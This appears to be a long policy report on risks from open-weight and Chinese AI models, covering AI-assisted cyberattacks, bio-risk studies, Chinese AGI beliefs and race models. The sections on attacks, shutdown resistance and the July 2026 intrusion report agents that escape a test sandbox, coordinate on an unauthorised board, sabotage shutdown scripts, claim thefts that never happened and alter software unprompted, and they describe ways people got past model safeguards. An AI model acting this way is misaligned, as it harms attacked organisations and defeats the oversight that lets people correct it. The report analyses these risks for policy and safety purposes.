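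The table exaggerates the advantage a criminal would get from a closed model, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the versions the public can use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the network. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. For someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, K3 may be the stronger hacking tool.

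Open models are also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. The price difference matters most to attackers running routine attacks on thousands of targets.

The best closed models have meanwhile moved well past The Last Ones. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardened network, starting without any login details. Help Net Security reports a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported results only for OpenAI's models, so this test doesn't show how far an open model would get. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, so an open model would match it between January and April 2027 if open models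 kept trailing by four to seven months. They may take longer, though, after this year's jumps in hacking ability.

### Attacks that ran on DeepSeek

Artex, a program released in the summer of 2026, connects a language model to a team of hacking agents. Its Chinese developer said it was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Criminals used it in the South Korean bank break-ins that the House committees cited. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the attackers took sensitive data from two banks. They relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, and also ran Claude Code and Grok.

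On 13 November the FBI warned that Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable, fairly cheap and showed no guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

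The security company Check Point got an unusual view of the attackers' side because ten Artex installations had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes what the company found:

- One operator set agents on grey-market services that sign iPhone apps, hoping to steal the certificates that vouch for an app's origin. In about two weeks the agents collected more than 300, of which three passed every check and were fully usable.
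- Another operator gave agents 292 objectives, mostly thefts of cryptocurrency, and left them to it. They found serious weaknesses but stole nothing, and some reported successful thefts that had never happened.
- In the same campaign an agent discovered that it could alter the apps a cryptocurrency service distributed to its customers, and did so without anyone telling it to. Someone later restored the original file, and Check Point saw no sign that the operator profited.

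Check Point estimated that the certificate theft used 36 billion tokens and cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's prices. AISI's long test run cost about 71 times as much with Claude Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that ratio, the theft would have cost roughly $50,000 to $107,000, which is a lot for three usable certificates. The comparison is rough because the thieves may have used a different DeepSeek model and prices depend on how a model is used. Still, it suggests that a cheap model can make some attacks worthwhile that a better, more expensive one would not.

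Ten installations run by careless people are a poor sample of hackers, and not every copy of Artex is used by criminals. According to TechRadar, the security firm Censys found 1,465 exposed installations and saw other common attack tools on only about a tenth of them.

It is also unclear whether open weights played a role in these attacks. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access to the same models through its own service, and none of the accounts shows that an attacker downloaded a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had DeepSeek find targets and launch attacks on its own, though Unit 42 could confirm damage only from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. Forkast reports that the hacker used DeepSeek's service after safety controls on Claude and OpenAI's models had blocked the work. A closed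 model with equally weak controls would have worked just as well for this hacker.

But because the weights are public, DeepSeek couldn't end the attacks now by screening requests to its own service. Similarly, archived copies and modified versions of Artex kept circulating after its developer took the code down in October.

### Attacks that ran on closed models

Hackers had used a closed model for the same kind of work a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running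 defensive tests. Claude also claimed successes it hadn't had, much like the Artex agents that hallucinated stealing cryptocurrency.

Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A closed model's main advantage here is that its developer can respond this way, though the response came too late for the organisations already breached.

In July 2026 Check Point's head of threat intelligence told Defense One (2026) that most hackers still preferred closed models from the major commercial providers. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) explains that mainstream services are more capable and easier to use than underground ones. Attackers misuse the mainstream services by splitting a malicious request into steps that look harmless, or by using other people's accounts. One criminal campaign stole AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files.

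By November, Chinese models dominated the ten installations Check Point examined, and American models appeared on only three. Safeguards visibly intervened only against one operator, who was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Attackers may have moved towards open models over the autumn, but this sample covers users of one Chinese tool, who may differ from hackers in general.

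Counts of known AI-assisted attacks probably understate how often attackers use open models. Defense One reports that investigators who learned an attacker had used AI usually did so because the attacker made a mistake or the AI provider was monitoring use. No provider monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own machine, so investigators would usually learn of its use only if the attacker made a mistake.

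On the evidence so far, cheap models with weak controls have made attacks easier and more numerous, without giving hackers abilities that the best closed models lack. A state-sponsored group can get around a closed model's safeguards, so it gains little from an open one. Criminals with small budgets and modest skills probably gain the most.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, it tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it, with web access, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained it to hack in the same way, using exercises in which it had to break into software.

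The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. gpt-oss might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the model.

This was a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because it measured what users could turn the model into. But it has weaknesses as a guide to later models. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a future attacker may have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. More importantly, open models have improved a great deal since then. The month it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its new closed model, GPT-5, as "High" in biology as a precaution, without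 firm evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

K2.6 may be better or worse at biology than its general score suggests, and the gpt-oss result can't show that K2.6 or its successors are safe. The main official tests don't settle this either, because the British and American institutes tested only hacking when they assessed Kimi K3. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its comparison of open and closed models.

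AISI reports that frontier models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this sort of ability helps novices. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

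Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the difference about 70% of the time, by a standard approximation.

The results for individual tasks hint at a modest benefit from AI, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a small hindrance or a large benefit.

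The trial used closed models from mid-2025. It is a fair guide to the open models of early 2026, which had roughly caught up with them. If the closed models gave novices little help, the first open models of similar ability probably did too. The trial can't settle what the open models of late 2026 add. Those came more than half a year later and are much better at planning and carrying out long tasks, which might matter to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask next. There appears to be no comparable laboratory trial with newer models.

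There is even less to go on for chemical weapons, since neither OpenAI's worst-case training nor the novice trial covered them.

### Models that resist shutdown

Researchers often use a shutdown exercise to test whether a model will act against people's wishes. They give the model a task, tell it that a script will switch it off before it finishes, and see whether it disables the script.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, assessed an updated DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, in November 2026. The model reportedly interfered with a shutdown script at rates of 40% and 12%. Both figures are second-hand and provisional, and they are hard to interpret without the exact instructions used for each.

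*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes similar tests in which closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script. The rate depended heavily on how clearly the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown and where they put that instruction. One model interfered in up to 97% of runs despite being explicitly told not to. So even if the DeepSeek figures are right, they don't show that open models are more inclined to resist shutdown than closed ones.

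A high rate also doesn't mean that a model is trying to survive, since it may be treating the script as an obstacle to finishing its task. The owner of the computer can still cut the power. But if the behaviour did prove dangerous, DeepSeek could correct it only in later versions, not in the copies of the August version that people already have.

Concordia has tried to make such tests more regular with a platform it launched in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces the platform, which tracks 15 leading developers in China and elsewhere for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Developers publish their own assessments, but these don't follow a common standard and outsiders haven't verified them.

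### The July 2026 intrusion

The best evidence that AI agents can cause serious trouble without being told to is the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were running on OpenAI models whose safeguards the company had relaxed for a hacking evaluation. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* summarises how the agents escaped their test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to reach their objective.

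METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack and did a great deal of damage, though their main goal seemed to be the ordinary one of understanding how the evaluation scored them.

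So far, the danger has appeared first in a closed developer's own laboratory, where the most capable models are. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the attack or ensure that OpenAI discovered its role quickly. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then contain the agents, and it later paused some of its training.

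OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for a test, but anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. Large groups of agents also seem affordable, since the certificate thieves processed 36 billion tokens for about the price of a laptop. Once an open model became as capable as OpenAI's July agents, many more people could therefore repeat the accident.

Size gives some protection against a model copying itself from machine to machine. Kimi K3 is far too large to hide on an office computer, and the smaller open models are less capable. But an escaped agent wouldn't have to copy its weights. It could be a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. Greig reports that Amazon has described criminal groups that used stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys. People set up that operation, but an agent might keep itself running on other people's accounts in the same way.

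### Safeguards inside the weights

A company that publishes weights has to build its protections into the model itself. Companies usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and users can cheaply undo the training, as testers did with Z.ai's model.

A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods, which alter a model after its main training.

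How much protection that gives depends on the obstacles the attacker faces. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One high-end server chip could do that in roughly nine hours. The attacker therefore needs little computing power, but the difficulty of collecting so much specialised text may stop an amateur. A state weapons programme would already have the text, but it would also need the model less.

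A more basic weakness of filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues found, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. An intelligent model with web access may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if it is online. OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, so it was right to give the altered model a web browser in its worst-case test. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* also used small models, and a much larger one may be able to work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

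Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a model that is useful to most customers, but it can't filter out hacking skill without making the model worse at programming. It is even less clear what a developer would filter out to prevent shutdown resistance, which seems to come from pursuing a task too single-mindedly.

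AISI believes that no current method guarantees safety, but that combining several could reduce the risk. A developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and then, as OpenAI did, attack its own model before deciding whether to release it. These steps would protect the public only from abilities that earlier open models lack.

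## Whether Chinese developers and officials expect AGI soon

Talk of a race to AGI assumes that China has joined it. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", but a country can want to lead in AI without expecting human-level AI soon, or at all. People who argue about this often run five questions together:

1. Does a Chinese firm aim to build AGI?
2. When does it expect AGI to arrive?
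3. Does it expect to get there before American firms?
4. Does it think that arriving first would bring a lasting advantage?
5. What does the Chinese government believe?

A laboratory can aim to build AGI without expecting it this decade, as physicists do with fusion power. A firm that expects AGI in three years may think an American company will build it, or that everyone will have it a few months later. "Soon" here means within years rather than decades. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used the same standard in early 2025 when it staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI.

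### What the founders want

Several founders have spoken openly about pursuing AGI or superintelligence. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, spoke of research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human wishes. The Skeptic replies that others don't share this enthusiasm. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI, and the start-up 01.AI had backed away from building its own foundation models.

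Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2026 that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. He named Liang and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions.

In September 2025, Wu devoted a conference speech to superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea before. Wu said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself.

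How bold that was depends on what he meant by AGI. In the speech, he described it as human-level general cognitive ability. Earlier in 2025, he had said it would perform more than 80% of human capabilities. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), one of the speech's key points was that AGI should free people from 80% of routine work. Software could take over most routine work and still fall well short of human-level intelligence.

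Wu also sells cloud computing, which superintelligent machines would need in large amounts. TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is about 26% growth a year, which a successful cloud company might plan for without expecting superintelligence.

The fullest account of a Chinese founder's views is a leaked transcript. In May 2026 Liang answered investors' questions online for about four hours, and the transcript began to circulate in July. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated some of the answers and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. The recording is probably genuine, since the South China Morning Post had already reported in June, citing a source, that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI at an online meeting with investors in May. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*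 also mentions reports that the leak made him so angry that he paused a new funding round. Transcription and translation may still have distorted individual phrases.

According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary of DeepSeek's investor meeting by the Chinese news site iFeng, Liang called AGI the company's only main line of work and said it was giving up video generation, 3D and other popular products to improve its chances of getting there. Founders often tell investors such things, but Liang also put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half of the funding round, which is good evidence that he means it. It is weaker evidence that he expects AGI soon, because he also told the investors that selling access to the models could support a listed company if progress stopped.

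### When they expect it

None of these founders has given a date that shows whether they expect AGI soon, though Liang's roadmap comes closest. According to iFeng's summary, the step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and the step for 2026 was agents. Next comes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work without its developer retraining it. After that, AI would help build its successors, and robots would come last.

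If each step took a year, AI would be improving itself in 2028, though Liang didn't give that timeline. He told investors that nobody in the world had found a method of continual learning that really worked, but that general intelligence would follow easily once someone did.

Liang doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. When an investor asked about this, he replied, "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear." He explained that progress could speed up because AI can accelerate AI research. DeepSeek already judges a new model first by whether it helps the company build the next one. Liang also saw no limit to what larger language models could achieve. American laboratories give much the same reasons for expecting AGI soon.

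ChinaTalk's writers thought Liang didn't sound like he was in a hurry. DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and choose at least half of their own work. But Liang believes good research needs a relaxed atmosphere, so he might run the company this way even if he were in a hurry.

Other founders' remarks are also hard to turn into forecasts. At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Tang called AGI a very long-term pursuit, but he also said that better memory and continual learning, both on Zhipu's list for 2026, might be a chance to make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

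### Who they expect to lead

The best-known estimate of China's chances came from the same summit, where the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and added that "Twenty percent is already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). But Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also gives less than 20%. In either version, he thought an American company much more likely to lead.

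Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China, and that American labs could use much of it for next-generation research. Alibaba used most of its computing power just to serve customers.

Tang was also cautious. He said recent open releases might make people think that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, when "our gap might still be widening", because the Americans kept most of their large models closed. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was fairly optimistic. He said China quickly reproduces whatever others discover, and often improves on it. But he wanted to see progress in chipmaking machines, a stronger market for business software, and more researchers willing to try unproven ideas.

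Lin's pessimism deserves more weight than Yao's optimism. Lin called the question "dangerous" because speakers at such an event aren't supposed to be discouraging, and people rarely talk down their own side's chances to impress an audience. But the question was about the leading company, not about AGI. Someone could give the same 20% whether they doubted that AGI was near or expected an American company to build it in 2028.

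Liang told investors he hoped to cut the American lead to six months or even three with a fraction of the computing power. A second summary, iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, though this may refer to computing power rather than models. Liang thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but said this would not yet be AGI.

### Whether a lead would last

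Liang seems not to think that whoever reaches AGI first could turn a short lead into lasting dominance. Some Americans do think so, and want to get there first for that reason. The January 2025 Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him as saying, "Even if OpenAI is closed-source, it cannot stop others from catching up." In the leaked meeting he predicted that AI would become too large an industry for anyone to monopolise. If AI grew to a tenth of the economy, he said, history would abandon anyone who tried to keep all the gains.

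He does think timing matters. He ranked time second, after cost, among the things that decide competition between frontier models, and said that arriving a few months earlier or later could change the outcome completely. His belief that AI speeds up AI research also seems to conflict with the idea that nobody can keep a lead, since the best model would give its owner the most help in building the next one. Both could be true if followers get nearly as much help from their own models, or if the leader publishes its work. The excerpts don't show how he reconciles them.

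Wu predicted that five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, and he wants Alibaba to be one of them. A place in that group would be a large reward for arriving early, but he didn't describe a race with only one winner.

### What Beijing wants

Founders don't speak for the government, and the argument that China isn't racing is strongest for officials. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for developing what translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese term is the ambiguous one Luong warned about. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a few months later an article in People's Daily, the Party newspaper, explained the term as meaning a system that can do many tasks, unlike specialised AI. The industry ministry then made the technology a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects the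 ministry described were to use data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the better case, above all on government policy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, from September 2025, agreed. It reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough. It also reported that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee on China in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI.

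The advisers held different views. Gao Wen, who heads a state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, is the main evidence on both sides. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Sceptics take this focus on adoption as a sign that Beijing wants better factories and hospitals. The 2035 milestone also fits poorly with a belief that AGI is a few years away, though governments may make ten-year plans out of habit.

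Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing treats frontier research and adoption as supporting each other, not as alternatives. It traces the goal of AGI back to a 2017 national plan that listed theories of general AI among its research subjects. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, tasked with building agents that have core human cognitive abilities. Shanghai set up its own programme in April 2025. The same month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

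The Beijing institute is Jamestown's best example, since agents with human cognitive abilities are clearly more than factory software. Other parts of Jamestown's case depend on always translating the ambiguous term as AGI. Jamestown counts a 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence", which drew more than 120 companies and came with a centre for bringing the technology into industry. That sounds like a contest for general-purpose AI. The passages Jamestown quotes from the AI Plus plan don't contain the term. They concern scientific models, software agents and companies built around AI, which Jamestown describes as "AGI-adjacent".

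Jamestown is right that a government can push adoption and still want AGI. Its evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state fund research towards AGI, but not that Xi or his colleagues expect it soon. A policy of adoption also doesn't mean that China leads in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found contradictory surveys. In one from 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI, but the Americans were slightly ahead in building it fully into their business.

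### Money and chips

Chinese budgets for AI are much smaller than American ones. Alibaba announced a plan to spend $52 billion over three years, or about $17 billion a year, which was then the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. Brookings put the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but spread it over robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and much else.

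A small budget can reflect a lack of money or chips as easily as doubt that AGI is near. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate says that Chinese firms would build huge clusters if American export controls let them. The Skeptic's reply, the strongest argument in the debate, is that by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across many small data centres, some of them barely used. A government that expected AGI soon and wanted a Chinese firm to build it would have good reason to bring those chips together.

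There was little sign of a crash programme to build AGI by mid-2026. Liang complained that far too many Chinese companies were training foundation models, which spread resources thin. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang also said that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk cautions that he was reassuring investors about his finances, and he claimed to need Huawei's chips less than his rivals did because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" ones. Still, a crash programme would probably have given more chips and money to the laboratory most openly committed to AGI.

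### What giving weights away reveals

Some people infer from Chinese firms' open-weight releases that these firms do not expect AGI soon. They reason that a firm that thought it was about to build AGI would not give its work away. This assumes that such a firm would also think that today's weights would help rivals build AGI, that a lead is worth protecting, and that secrecy would protect it.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference those extra assumptions make. Let A mean that a firm expects AGI soon and O that it publishes its best weights. Then

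P(A | O) = P(O | A) P(A) / [P(O | A) P(A) + P(O | not A) P(not A)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that we start with a 50% probability that the firm expects AGI soon, and that a firm that doesn't expect it has an 80% chance of publishing. The conclusion then depends on how likely a firm that does expect AGI soon is to publish.

| If the firm expects AGI soon, its chance of publishing is | Our estimate that it expects AGI soon falls from 50% to |
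|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 47% |

Releasing a model's weights is strong evidence that a developer doesn't expect AGI soon if developers who do expect it nearly always keep their weights private, but it is almost no evidence either way if developers trailing the leaders release weights whatever they expect.

The bottom row seems to describe Chinese firms most accurately. When Moonshot still kept its models closed, Yang called AGI the only meaningful thing to do. At the January 2026 summit, after the company had begun to publish its models, he still argued that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. His stated aim had stayed the same, and his earlier remark that laggards are the ones who open their models suggests that competitive position had more to do with the change of policy.

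Liang told investors that DeepSeek would publish its strongest model. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, says more cautiously that the top models are "likely" to stay open. Wu promised to keep Qwen open in the speech where he set out his path to superintelligence, though Alibaba keeps some models closed. Neither man gave a date, so their statements don't disprove the inference outright, but they show that developers can commit to openness while talking seriously about AGI.

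Besides the commercial motives described earlier, there are several reasons why a firm that expects AGI soon might still publish:

- It may think secrecy buys little time, as Liang said of OpenAI.
- It may need researchers. Liang told an interviewer that open source "attracts talent", according to Fortune (2025), and a laboratory close to AGI would want talent even more than others do.
- It may doubt that rivals can make good use of the weights. Liang said he worried only that a competitor would be unable to run DeepSeek's model.
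- It may not think the technology dangerous. The dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting.
- It may plan to stop publishing once it takes the lead.
- It may want to please Beijing, which encourages open source.

The American firms OpenAI and Anthropic talk most about AGI and keep their best models closed, but this is weak evidence that expecting AGI soon leads developers to keep models closed. Both firms also lead the field and earn their money by selling access, so they would have reason to stay closed even if they thought AGI was fifty years away.

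The number of Chinese firms that publish doesn't help much either, because their releases aren't independent evidence of what Chinese developers in general believe. Once DeepSeek gave away a strong model, its competitors found it harder to charge for weaker ones, and they would have felt that pressure whatever they believed about AGI. If releases by seven firms were independent, they would lower the estimated probability that Chinese developers in general expect AGI soon from 50% to 28%, since each release multiplies the odds by 7/8 on the figures in the bottom row.

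The same reasoning applies if a Chinese firm stops publishing its weights. On the bottom row's figures, a believer withholds its weights 30% of the time and a non-believer 20%, so withholding would raise the estimated chance that the firm is a believer to only 60%. Observers who took it as proof that the firm had seen signs of AGI would be making the same mistake in reverse.

### What changed in 2026

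On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China has held the conference since 2018, but Xi had never attended before (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). His attendance shows that AI has become more important to him, though his words give less evidence of what he thinks about AGI.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. None of his four main points, on open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance, set AGI as a goal. His promises to developing countries were practical: 5,000 training places, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. After mentioning the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides economic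 policy from 2026 to 2030, he talked about AI Plus, smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing.

He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that nobody would worry about catastrophe from AGI without believing in it. That may be true, but a government can prepare for a danger it thinks is distant or unlikely, and China's government has many reasons to want control over AI that have nothing to do with AGI. For example, Baidu had to wait months in 2023 for permission to open its chatbot to the public.

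Concern about losing control of AI is a poor guide to who expects AGI. Xi talks about that risk without setting AGI as a goal, while Liang has staked a fortune on AGI and apparently said nothing to his investors about its dangers. Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, raised them at the January summit, saying that people want AI to take on harder tasks and fear that it may surpass them. Concordia's tests of whether Chinese models resist shutdown show that some specialists in Beijing take loss of control seriously, but Concordia doesn't build the models.

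Self-improving AI has become a more prominent goal for developers. Wu made it the last stage of his roadmap in 2025, and by May 2026 Liang was calling the use of AI to help develop AI the fastest route to AGI. If other Chinese laboratories have reached the same conclusion, they may now expect AGI sooner than they did at the time of ChinaTalk's debate.

Chinese investors have probably become more open to the idea of AGI too. Allen Zhu, a well-known venture capitalist, used to call believers in AGI delusional, but in February 2025 he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe" in it. Forbes put DeepSeek's value between $1 billion and $10 billion at the time of ChinaTalk's debate, and its 2026 funding round valued it at about $52 billion. Part of that increase must reflect ordinary hopes of revenue rather than belief in AGI.

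It is harder to say whether Chinese developers have become more hopeful of leading. Lin gave his 20% estimate six months before the launch of Kimi K3, which newer American models soon overtook in the rankings. Officials' views may also have changed since The Wire China described their advisers' doubts in September 2025, but Xi's speech doesn't show that they have.

Apart from one leaked transcript, all of this evidence is what people chose to say. Founders want money from investors and goodwill from Beijing. Officials keep their documents vague because many ministries have to accept them. Americans who quote these statements often have their own interests, since a Chinese sprint to AGI is a good argument for supporting American laboratories. Liang's anger over the leak makes another one less likely.

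How developers and officials use scarce resources is more reliable evidence of their expectations than what they say. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 watching for the government or major investors to concentrate resources rapidly while changing their public tone. A secret programme might avoid the change of tone, but it would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, and other Chinese companies would notice that they could no longer buy such chips.

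## How the lag and beliefs about AGI affect the race

American companies and officials have to decide how fast to move without knowing what China's leaders believe about AGI. Economists and political scientists study such problems with models of races in which safety precautions slow competitors down. These models help show when a short lag makes a race more dangerous, though they can't measure the real danger.

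### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

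A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can either let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average, or overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e (or at 1, if Δ is larger than e), and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

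| Leader's advantage | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.1) | 80% | 90% |
| Wide (0.4) | 20% | 60% |

An advantage of 0.1 means that the follower could catch up by dropping a tenth of full precautions. The equivalent lag in months depends on how long the precautions take. If dropping all of them would save a laboratory ten months, a four-month lag would be an advantage of 0.4, and the risk at full enmity would be 60%. If it would save twenty months, the same lag would be an advantage of only 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. Nobody has measured how much time would be saved, so the percentages show only how the risk changes with the lag.

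The result also depends on strong assumptions. The first AI must be powerful enough to end the race, the team with the highest score must always win, and only the winner's precautions can matter. Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Later models relax several of these assumptions, and some of their conclusions are the opposite.

### What rivals know about each other

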